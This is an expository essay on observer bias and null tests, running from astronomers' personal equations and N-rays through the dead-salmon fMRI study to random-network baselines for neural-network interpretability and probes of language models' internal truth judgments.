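The astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, who worked at Königsberg in Prussia, read about the dismissal years later and realized, as Maskelyne had not, that the difference had to be involuntary. Kinnebrook must have wanted to observe earlier, since that would have brought him closer to what everyone took to be right, but he had not managed it. Letters quoted in *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) show that in 1819 Bessel had still thought an observer could train himself out of such an error.

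Bessel began to compare himself with other astronomers. One of them, Walbeck, timed stars 1.04 seconds later than he did, a larger gap than the one for which Kinnebrook had lost his job. In May 1823 Bessel used such comparisons to predict the gap between two other astronomers, Friedrich Argelander and Wilhelm Struve. Argelander timed stars 1.22 seconds later than Bessel. Struve had timed them slightly earlier than Walbeck, which made him 0.80 seconds later than Bessel. If each man's error was constant, Argelander should be 0.42 seconds later than Struve.

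Argelander then visited Struve's observatory, where a direct comparison gave a difference of only about 0.2 seconds. At least one of the four men had changed how he timed stars. Bessel wrote to Struve that their timings evidently varied, that he himself surely did not observe correctly, and that at least two of the other three did not either. He added that nobody had a better claim to be right than anyone else, so astronomers could not rely on absolute times.

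### The personal equation and its drift

Astronomers came to call an observer's habitual error his personal equation, though Hoffmann points out that Bessel never used the phrase. If one observer is always 0.8 seconds later than another, subtracting 0.8 seconds from his times makes the two sets comparable, but both may still be wrong by the other observer's error.

For many purposes, a constant delay in an observer's timings doesn't matter. The astronomer Bernhard Nicolai told Bessel in 1821 that someone who times every star late by the same amount still gets the intervals between stars right. Errors arise when a second observer with a different delay takes over partway through a series, so Nicolai advised against this. Longitude is harder because it usually involves observers in two places. Suppose a star takes 600.0 seconds to pass from the meridian of one town to that of another further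 west. If the observer in the western town records stars 0.8 seconds later than his colleague does, they will find 600.8 seconds. If they then swap towns, they will find 599.2, and the average of the two results will be correct, provided that neither man's timing habits have changed in between.

William Rogers, who directed an observatory at Alfred University in New York State, tested whether such habits stay the same. *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations* (1869) describes how he mounted artificial stars made of paper on a revolving cylinder. When a star reached a fixed point, the apparatus broke an electric circuit, which recorded the moment automatically. The observer pressed a key when the star appeared to cross a wire a little further on. The cylinder took 0.77 seconds to cover that distance, so any difference between 0.77 seconds and the recorded interval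 was the observer's error. Rogers therefore had a known time to compare observations against, which Maskelyne and Bessel had lacked. The average difference between Rogers and his colleague Edward Tomlinson was similar for paper stars (0.093 seconds) and real ones (0.116 seconds), which suggests that the paper stars were a reasonable substitute.

Between 19 and 25 November 1867, Rogers's error went from −0.118 to +0.025 seconds, although he thought each day's figure was reliable to about a hundredth of a second. On 23 November he differed from another colleague, Herbert Babcock, by −0.101 seconds, and six days later by +0.047. Using the earlier figure to correct the later timings would have increased the discrepancy from 0.047 to 0.148 seconds.

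Rogers looked for causes by observing in the most painful position he could assume, in freezing air, and after nights without sleep. He also fasted for 30 hours, and his error shifted by about 0.03 seconds on average while he was hungry. More troublingly, the observers' knowledge may have affected the results. On 21 November Rogers looked at his own figures for the first time, and his error shrank in the following days. It had begun to shrink before he looked, so this alone proves little. But in later trials an observer assumed that he was pressing the key too late, and the error shifted again. Rogers concluded that it might be better for observers not to know their personal equations. He also admitted that expecting this result might have helped to produce it.

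By then many astronomers had given up counting ticks. They pressed a key instead, and a chronograph marked the moment on a moving sheet beside the beats of the clock. They no longer had to listen to the clock, but they still had to decide when to press, and Rogers measured the errors they made in pressing such a key. Around 1890 the Repsold firm in Hamburg built a device that removed most of that decision. The observer kept a movable wire on the star as it drifted, and the wire's carriage closed electrical contacts at fixed positions. Differences between observers became much smaller.

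### Blondlot's new rays

In 1903 Blondlot was studying X-rays at the University of Nancy, using a small electric spark as a detector. The spark sometimes brightened when, by his reasoning, no X-rays could be responsible. He attributed this to a new radiation, which he called N-rays, after Nancy. He later reported that gas burners and electric lamps emitted N-rays, that the rays passed through aluminium, and that quartz and brick could store them. His colleague Augustin Charpentier reported that the human body emitted them too.

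In most of these experiments, the detector was a person who looked at a faint spark, a tiny flame or a dimly glowing screen and judged whether it had become slightly brighter. Blondlot warned that this took practice and that some people never learned to see the change. A physicist who saw nothing could therefore be told that he lacked the skill, as in the experimenters' regress.

Historians count about 300 papers on N-rays, written within a few years by a hundred or more scientists and doctors. Most of the reported detections came from France, while many physicists elsewhere tried and saw nothing. Skeptic suggests that national pride may have played a part, since a German had discovered X-rays. That is a guess about motives, but the pattern should have worried people, because N-rays ought to brighten a screen in Berlin as much as one in Nancy.

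The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. Blondlot believed that an aluminium prism spread N-rays into a spectrum. To map it, an experimenter moved a thin phosphorescent line across the beam in a dark room and noted where the line brightened. Wood could see no change in the line. His letter to *Nature*, reproduced in Kook Science's *N ray*, records his surprise at hearing that bright and dark places lay less than a tenth of a millimetre apart in a much wider beam. His hosts told him that this was one of the rays' astounding properties.

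Wood then removed the prism in the dark. According to the American Physical Society's article *September 1904*, Blondlot did not know this and continued to report the same pattern. This was a null test, because Blondlot's own theory ruled out a spectrum in that place without the prism. If an observer is as likely to report a spectrum without the prism as with it, the likelihood ratio of his report is 1.

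Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant to use the screen to work out whether the prism's edge pointed left or right. They were wrong in all three trials, and blamed fatigue. Someone who is guessing has a 1 in 8 chance of being wrong three times running. Someone who can tell 95% of the time has a 1 in 8,000 chance, so the result favours guessing by a factor of 1,000. If fatigue had lowered their accuracy to 70%, the factor would be only about 5. If it had reduced them to guessing, nothing they reported in that state, including these trials, would be evidence for or against N-rays.

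In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dim clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood, one of the few materials that were not supposed to give off the rays, and the observer saw the clock just as well.

Wood's experiment showed that the observers' reports did not depend on the things that were supposed to control the rays. Those reports were almost the only evidence for N-rays, so little reason remained to believe the rays existed. Skeptic says the experiment proved that N-rays did not exist, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

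### Why agreement added so little

Suppose an observer reports that a screen has brightened 90% of the time when he believes rays are reaching it and 10% of the time when he believes they are blocked, whatever is actually happening. If he always knows whether the lamp is covered, he will report brightening nine times as often when it is uncovered as when it is covered, and he will seem to detect the rays reliably. But if someone else tosses a coin to decide whether to cover the lamp, and does so out of his sight, his beliefs will no longer follow the lamp, and he will report brightening equally often in both conditions.

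The observer's expectation is a confound, like neat handwriting in the marking of essays. Blinding removes the correlation between that expectation and what is being measured.

Adding more observers does not remove a bias they all share. If a hundred physicists know when the lamp is uncovered and expect the screen to brighten, most of them will report that it did, whether or not N-rays exist. Their errors are not independent, so the hundredth report adds little evidence to the first. A single observer who did not know where the prism was could have provided better evidence.

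Once astronomers knew that a colleague recorded every star 0.8 seconds late, they could subtract 0.8 seconds from his times. This remedy would not have worked for Blondlot's readings in Nancy, because his error changed with whatever he believed about the apparatus. Blinding would not have helped Kinnebrook, because he would have been just as late for a star he had never heard of.

Real errors can combine habit and expectation. Rogers's error was partly a habit and perhaps partly a response to what he had read about himself, so he wanted observers to be measured without being told the results. Using instruments doesn't automatically remove the effect of expectation. Blondlot's photographs seemed to show the spark brightening, but they combined many short exposures, and an assistant shifted the plate by hand between exposures with N-rays and those without. Wood pointed out that a person who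 knew which exposures were which might unconsciously make one kind slightly longer.

### Whether theory decides what people see

N-rays seem to support the claim that observation is theory-laden, meaning that what people observe depends partly on what they already believe. Norwood Russell Hanson argued for this claim in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined Tycho Brahe, who thought the Sun goes round the Earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought the reverse, watching the dawn together. Their eyes receive the same light, but Hanson held that in an important sense they see different things, because Tycho sees the Sun climbing and Kepler sees the Earth turning to bring it into view.

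Thomas Kuhn developed the idea in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He noted that astronomers had recorded Uranus at least seventeen times before 1781 and had taken it for a star. He also described an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, including a few impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people confidently identified the impossible cards as ordinary ones.

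These examples show that expectations affect what people look for, how they describe it and sometimes what they seem to see. They don't show that people who hold a theory can't observe anything that contradicts it. Tycho and Kepler would have agreed about when the edge of the Sun cleared the horizon. When Bruner and Postman lengthened the exposures, most people noticed that something was wrong with the cards, although nobody had warned them. Newton's theory led astronomers to look for both Neptune and Vulcan. A few observers reported seeing Vulcan, but others who hoped to find it looked where it should have been and didn't see it. Kinnebrook knew what time he was supposed to get and still recorded a different one.

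As Kuhn's defenders can point out, even the plainest of these observations relies on some theory, for example about clocks or telescopes, but it need not be the theory in dispute. Wood arrived in Nancy as a sceptic, so his failure to see the line brighten was no better as evidence than Blondlot's success. The prism test was better because it did not depend on Wood's ability to see faint changes in light. Both men could agree on whether the prism was in the apparatus and on what should happen to the spectrum without it.

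## A dead salmon in a brain scanner and false findings in untrained networks

Removing the prism without telling Blondlot was a null test of a human observer, but null tests also work on computer analyses. In 2009 a group of American psychologists used a dead salmon to test a common method of brain imaging. Other researchers have since run similar tests on methods for explaining neural networks, and several popular ones produced explanations even for untrained networks.

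### The salmon and 8,064 tests

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, which rises where nerve cells are more active. The scanner divides the space inside it into thousands of small blocks called voxels and measures all of them every few seconds. Researchers compare each voxel's signal during a task with its signal during rest.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon about 18 inches long in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations for ten seconds at a time, with twelve seconds of rest between them, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling.

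They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the task has no effect. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

For a single voxel, 0.001 is a strict threshold. But a voxel that does not respond to the photographs still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, and there were 8,064 of them:

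expected false positives = 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

If the voxels were independent, the chance that none would pass would be 0.999 to the power of 8,064, or about 1 in 3,200. A typical fMRI volume has about 130,000 voxels, so the same threshold would let through about 130 by chance. The salmon had 16 instead of the expected 8, but neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, partly because the software had blurred the images, so false positives come in clumps. The clumping also makes it risky to rely on a minimum cluster size to remove false positives.

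One of two common ways to correct for so many tests is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable probability by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise rate at 0.05, a voxel in the salmon would count as active only if its p-value were below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used a less strict version that accounts for the similarity of neighbouring voxels.

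The other way is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Chance alone would give about 8 of the salmon's voxels a p-value below 0.001. If 160 had passed, about 5% of them would be false, which many researchers would accept. With 16, about half would be false at best. When Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds of correction, no active voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted rate from 0.05 to 0.25.

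Software for these corrections was already widely available. When Bennett and colleagues published the experiment as a full paper in 2010, they reported that 74% of the fMRI studies they examined from the 2008 volume of the journal *NeuroImage* used a correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used one. The corrections can miss real responses, which helps explain why some researchers were reluctant to use them. For example, a voxel that really responds to the task, with a p-value of 0.0001, would fail the Bonferroni threshold above.

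The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* suggests that it may have changed how researchers publish their data. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, complain that people often cite it as proof that fMRI is unreliable, although its point was that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. They partly blame the study's only picture of the results, which shows the active voxels before correction and not the empty brain afterwards.

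### From an active region to a mental process

If a voxel in a living person's brain remains significant after every correction, something there probably did respond to the task, but this does not show what the person was thinking or feeling. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) criticised the habit of inferring mental processes too quickly from brain activity, which he called reverse inference.

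Brain imaging studies usually infer that a certain region becomes active when people use a certain mental process. Reverse inference goes from the active region back to the process. For example, one group scanned people while they punished cheats in an economic game and found activity in the striatum. Because other studies had linked the striatum to reward, the group inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another group found more striatal activity in mother rats suckling pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

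The reasoning is not deductively valid, because a brain region may be active during many processes. It would be valid if the striatum were active only during reward. Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to estimate how much evidence one such inference provides, rather than dismissing them all as worthless.

His example was Broca's area, a region at the front left of the brain that people associate with language. He searched BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, for comparisons that found activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide in this region.

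| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share with the region active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Dividing 19.1% by 8.5% gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If the odds that a task involves language are even before the scan, they are 2.3 to 1 afterwards, so the probability rises from 50% to 69%. If the probability was 20% beforehand, it rises to about 36%. Poldrack cites a common convention under which a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

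A smaller cube gave a better result, with a ratio of 4.5 at a width of 4 millimetres and 1.7 at 40 millimetres. Researchers who write about Broca's area often mean a region about as large as a 28-millimetre cube, so many of their inferences are probably weak.

These figures are rough because the database classifies experiments by topic, not by the mental processes people used. Someone doing a memory task may silently name the objects they are trying to remember. If many of the 199 "other" comparisons involved language in this way, Broca's area is a better sign of language than the table suggests. Poldrack thought stronger reverse inferences would require a more detailed classification of mental processes. Meanwhile, researchers can look for other evidence of the process, such as how long people take to answer.

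Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the chance of wrongly concluding that the region was active. It does not strengthen the reverse inference, which is weak because the region is often active when the process is not occurring.

### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Researchers also make many choices when turning scanner data into a published map, and competent people choose differently. Stanford News' *Complex data workflows contribute to reproducibility crisis in science, Stanford scientists say* (2020) describes a study Poldrack helped lead of how much those choices matter. Seventy teams received the same scans of 108 people who had taken part in a simulated gambling task. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about whether particular brain regions were active. The teams used different software and thresholds, and sometimes drew a region's boundaries differently. They mostly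 agreed on four hypotheses and mostly disagreed on the other five.

Taylor and colleagues don't think this shows that the results depended more on the analyst than on the brain. The teams had also submitted their statistical maps from before they applied a threshold, and a large group of these maps were strongly correlated with each other. The maps differed mostly in the strength of the effects, not in their location or sign. If the threshold is 3, a team that gets 3.1 for a region reports activity and a team that gets 2.9 reports none, although their results are nearly the same.

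Thresholds also made the results sensitive to small changes in the sample. Taylor and colleagues analyzed the same scans with up to 47 people and found that removing one person could reduce the number of significant clusters by 25% or increase it by 18%. They recommend showing weaker effects faintly in the published picture and outlining the significant regions.

Their argument explains much of the disagreement, though other researchers often take away a yes-or-no answer from a study. The similarity of the maps is also weaker evidence about the brain than it may seem, because all the teams used the same scans. If the 108 volunteers were unusual in some way, every map would share the resulting error. Checking for this would require scanning different people.

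### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Researchers can easily examine an artificial neural network that has learned nothing but is otherwise just like a trained one, which neuroscientists cannot do with a human brain. The network's adjustable settings, called weights, start as random numbers, and training gradually changes them, so a researcher can give a network random weights and analyse it exactly like a trained one.

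*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the study of how networks produce their outputs, argues that researchers should do this routinely. It includes a small demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after all its weights had been randomised. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and looked for internal activity that followed the labels. They found some with p-values below 0.05, because they had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for them. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the labels better than chance.

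Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but the probe's success has a different cause. Even a random network converts words into numbers consistently, so "terrible" produces similar activations each time it occurs. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that these activations go with negative reviews. The activations do contain the information the probe uses, but the network has learned nothing about films or opinions, because only the probe was trained.

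Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for, such as sentiment. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that is supposed to discover the features by itself. It rests on the hypothesis that a language model represents more features than a layer has activations, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time.

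The autoencoder turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, called latents, most of which are zero. Each latent *zⱼ* has a direction *dⱼ*, and adding up the directions in the right amounts should reproduce the original activations:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

In the standard version, training reduces the sum of two quantities, averaged over many inputs. One is the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction. The other is λ times the total size of the latents, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much sparseness matters compared with accuracy.

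Suppose a layer has only two activations, and three features have the directions (1, 0) for sport, (0, 1) for France and (0.6, 0.8) for cooking. The activations (3, 4) equal 3 units of sport plus 4 of France, or 5 units of cooking. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so the autoencoder's training objective favors cooking. If the text was about French football, that is the wrong answer, and the exact reconstruction does not reveal the mistake.

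Researchers interpret a latent by collecting passages that activate it and looking for what those passages have in common. Since there may be tens of thousands of latents, they usually ask a language model to write the descriptions. They then test each description by checking whether it helps a model predict where the latent is active.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It compared trained models with copies whose weights were replaced by random numbers of similar size. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

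In one control, they gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the autoencoders were detecting individual words, which remain distinguishable in a random network. If a latent is active whenever the word "Tuesday" occurs, "the word Tuesday" describes it very well, whether or not the network is trained.

The trained models did differ from the random ones in their later layers, where the trained models' latents tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect if the network had formed more abstract features. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words. This difference had little effect on the score, which measured whether a latent had an understandable pattern.

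The result does not hold everywhere. An earlier study of single-layer language models found that such scores separated trained from random networks well, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because individual words are already sparse and meaningful, while a useful chess idea, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not present in the input in the same way.

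### Random parts in the autoencoder

A different null test keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set either the directions of the latents or the patterns that activate them to random values, kept those values fixed, and trained the rest. In another version, the directions could move a limited distance from their random starting points. On Google's Gemma-2-2B model, these restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones. For interpretability, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On a test of making precise changes to the model's behaviour, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

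The version with limited movement is a less convincing null test than the others because its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Such an autoencoder may have learned something about the features, so its good scores do not show that random directions would do just as well.

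Korznikov and colleagues also ran a simulation that avoids this difficulty. They created 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 activations, and tested whether four autoencoder designs could recover the features. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

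These were reference cases, since the researchers had made the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, and those features may not behave like simulated ones. Even so, the simulation shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The salmon's active voxels disappeared after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many false explanations of networks would survive such a correction because they have other causes. It distinguishes four kinds of failure.

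| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, on arbitrary settings or on uncorrected tests | The 16 active voxels in the salmon |
| Poor fit | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the network badly | A straight line drawn through points that lie on a curve |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Activations that could mean either cooking or French football |
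| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe that can read sentiment in a random network, taken as proof that the network computes sentiment |

A larger sample reduces estimation error. With a million film reviews instead of 300, the chance correlations in the random version of BERT would shrink, but the probe would probably become more accurate because it would learn the traces of more words. If the researcher wrongly took that accuracy as a sign that the network understood reviews, more data would make the mistake look better supported.

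The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and traces it to two sources. The first is underspecification, which occurs when the data fit too many explanations. For example, if two activations are always equal, a probe can use either one, or any mixture of the two, and predict equally well. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict something from a network's activity, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, such as only simple ones.

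Overdetermination occurs when several pathways inside a network are each enough to produce the same behaviour. It mainly affects methods that look for causes by switching off parts of the network. Researchers have found that disabling an apparently important component sometimes changes little, because other components make up for it.

### Two pathways that are each enough

A circuit search looks for a small part of a network that reproduces some behaviour when everything else is switched off. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of small networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, as well as explanations in random networks. One reason is that even a network with only 20 components has 2²⁰, or about a million, subsets, and some may fit by accident, just as some of 8,064 voxels will pass a threshold.

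The paper also gives an example where the difficulty does not come from chance. A tiny network receives an input *X*, either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so it always equals *X*.

If a researcher switches B off by setting it to 0, the output still equals *X*, because A is enough. Switching off A instead has no effect either. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both therefore all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. A researcher who prefers the simplest explanation would reject the circuit with both, although it is the one that describes the whole network, and couldn't choose between the other two because they are equally simple.

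The researcher can break the tie by forcing a component to take a value it would not otherwise have.

| | Output when *X* = 0 | Output when *X* = 1 | Output when *X* = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when *X* = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

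Only the circuit with both components matches the network in every column. The three circuits have the same results in the first two columns, and testing more ordinary inputs would never distinguish them.

The paper generalises this by treating an explanation as a simplified model that should answer certain questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone forced A to 1. The error of an explanation *e* is its average error over those questions:

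*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(the network's answer, the answer from *e*)

Here *D* measures how far apart two answers are. If the smallest error is large, the explanation fits poorly. If exactly one of the permitted explanations has the smallest error, the explanation is identifiable. If several share it, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

If at least one permitted explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that do. But in this example the researcher already knew which questions would help. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

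### Comparing a network with random copies

To check whether training made any difference to a result, the paper proposes applying the same method to a trained network and to many random versions of it. Suppose a probe gets a certain accuracy on the trained network, and *k* of *B* random networks do at least as well. The p-value is then:

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network's accuracy, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is because, if the trained network were no different from the random ones, each of the 21 networks would have a 1 in 21 chance of having the highest accuracy. With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is exactly 0.05, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

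Twenty random networks are enough for a single comparison, but running more comparisons makes a false positive more likely, as it did in the salmon scan. A researcher who tests 12 layers of a network separately and uses the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, for each layer. That requires at least 239 random networks.

In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from each layer of BERT and of 100 versions of the model with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a more sensitive test might find a difference.

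Other experiments gave more favourable results. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks. According to the paper, the other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already present in the representation of each word. In a Pythia model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For this comparison, the researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers after them. The initial representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers preserved or slightly improved it. The final trained layers did far better than the random ones, so training had contributed something there.

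The choice of what to randomise determines what the test can show. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference. Randomising everything except the trained word representations tests whether the later layers contributed anything. Comparing the network with an earlier stage of its own training tests for what it learned after that point.

The paper states that "no dead salmon artifacts can remain" after a test against fully randomised networks. This is slightly too strong, because even a random network will pass at the 0.05 level up to 5% of the time. Passing is also a low bar, as the paper notes. In the network with two pathways, the circuit containing only A would probably do better than most circuits found in random networks, even though it leaves out half of how the network works.

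### Whether better methods or useful results would be enough

One objection is that these faults belong to particular methods, and that better methods will remove them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that most of the improvements so far, such as limiting the complexity of probes or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies, and that researchers would apply them more consistently if they recognised them as such. This is partly a dispute about what to call an improvement. The simulation by Korznikov and colleagues supports the objection to some extent, since one design recovered several times as many features as the others. But all four designs looked equally good by the usual measure of reconstruction, so the researchers could identify the best one only because they already knew the right answer.

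Other critics are realists, who believe that a trained network carries out one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. The paper replies that its argument is compatible with this belief, because realists also need evidence that favours the true algorithm over its rivals. In the example with two pathways, there was a fact about how the network worked, and a suitable experiment revealed it, although ordinary behaviour and a preference for simplicity had not. Researchers can also set any activation in a network to any value, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Realists therefore have some reason for optimism, but they do not yet have reason to believe a circuit that has passed only the weaker tests.

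A more practical objection is that an explanation need only be useful. A company that uses a probe to pick out angry emails may not care whether the network behind it has any concept of anger, as long as the probe works well on new emails. The paper accepts usefulness as a goal, but holds that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty. If a probe on a random network sorts the emails equally well, the company still has a working tool, but it has no evidence that the trained network represents anger. A program that counts angry words might also do the job more cheaply.

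## Probes for what a language model takes to be true

A company that uses a probe to sort angry emails only needs it to sort them accurately. Since 2022, researchers have tried to use probes for a harder task, finding out whether a language model takes a statement to be true even when the model's answer suggests the opposite.

Language models often produce falsehoods, sometimes despite having the right information, so reading a model's answer is not enough to tell what it takes to be true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that a model writes one word at a time, so a plausible word can lead to a false sentence. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is plausible because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin "Pluto is the smallest". GPT-4 completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet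 in the solar system, when it is the second largest. Azaria and Mitchell expected such an error to be detectable in the model's activations, because the truth of a sentence affects what is likely to come next. For example, a text is more likely to mention an old misconception after stating that the Sun orbits the Earth.

### Training a probe on labelled statements

A linear probe starts from the list of activations *x* at one layer of the network. Researchers usually take them from the end of the statement, since only there has the model processed all the words. The probe then computes a number between 0 and 1:

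*p*(*x*) = σ(*θ* · *x* + *b*)

Here *θ* · *x* is the weighted sum of the activations, *b* is a constant, and σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Suppose the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and *b* is 0.2. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1, so *p* is 0.73.

Researchers train the probe on statements already labelled true or false. The usual method, logistic regression, assigns a loss of −ln *p* to a true statement and −ln(1 − *p*) to a false one, where *p* is the probe's output. An output of 0.73 therefore gives a loss of 0.31 if the statement is true and 1.31 if it is false. Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to reduce the average loss. The weights *θ* define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

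Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true. They made most of the false ones by swapping entries in a table, giving hydrogen, for instance, an atomic number of 34. Their classifier was a small neural network, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning patterns specific to one topic. Using the best layer of OPT-6.7b, its accuracy averaged 71%, ranging from 61% for animals to 81% for cities.

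When the model was instead given a few labelled examples and asked to label the next statement, it was right only 54% of the time. A classifier trained on the activations of BERT, the older model, also scored 54%. The worry about probes on random networks was that they might only recognise words. BERT's activations contain plenty of information about words, so the BERT classifier's low score is some evidence that the classifier for OPT-6.7b did more than recognise them.

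### Finding a direction without labels

People can label only the questions they can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The researcher writes each yes-no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe gives the first version a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the second a probability *p*⁻. Training then reduces this loss, averaged over all the questions:

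*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could satisfy the first by giving everything a probability of 0.5. For the question "Are cats mammals?", some possible outputs have these losses:

| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
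| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although only one correctly classifies cats as mammals. The method can find a direction but cannot determine which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. The loss also falls as the probe's outputs move from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 1 and 0, regardless of the model's state, so an output of 0.99 does not mean that the model is 99% confident.

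One version of each question always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the probe could learn merely to separate those two words. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each one, and did the same for "No". Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels.

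They also tried to mislead the models by placing several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of answers from a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe was right and the model's answer was wrong on at least 12.9% of the questions.

UnifiedQA has one part that processes the question and another that writes the answer, and the probe took its activations from the first. Information about the right answers could have been present there without affecting what the second part wrote. The probe's results therefore don't show that UnifiedQA had the right answers and copied the errors in its prompt anyway.

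### What happens when the statements contain "not"

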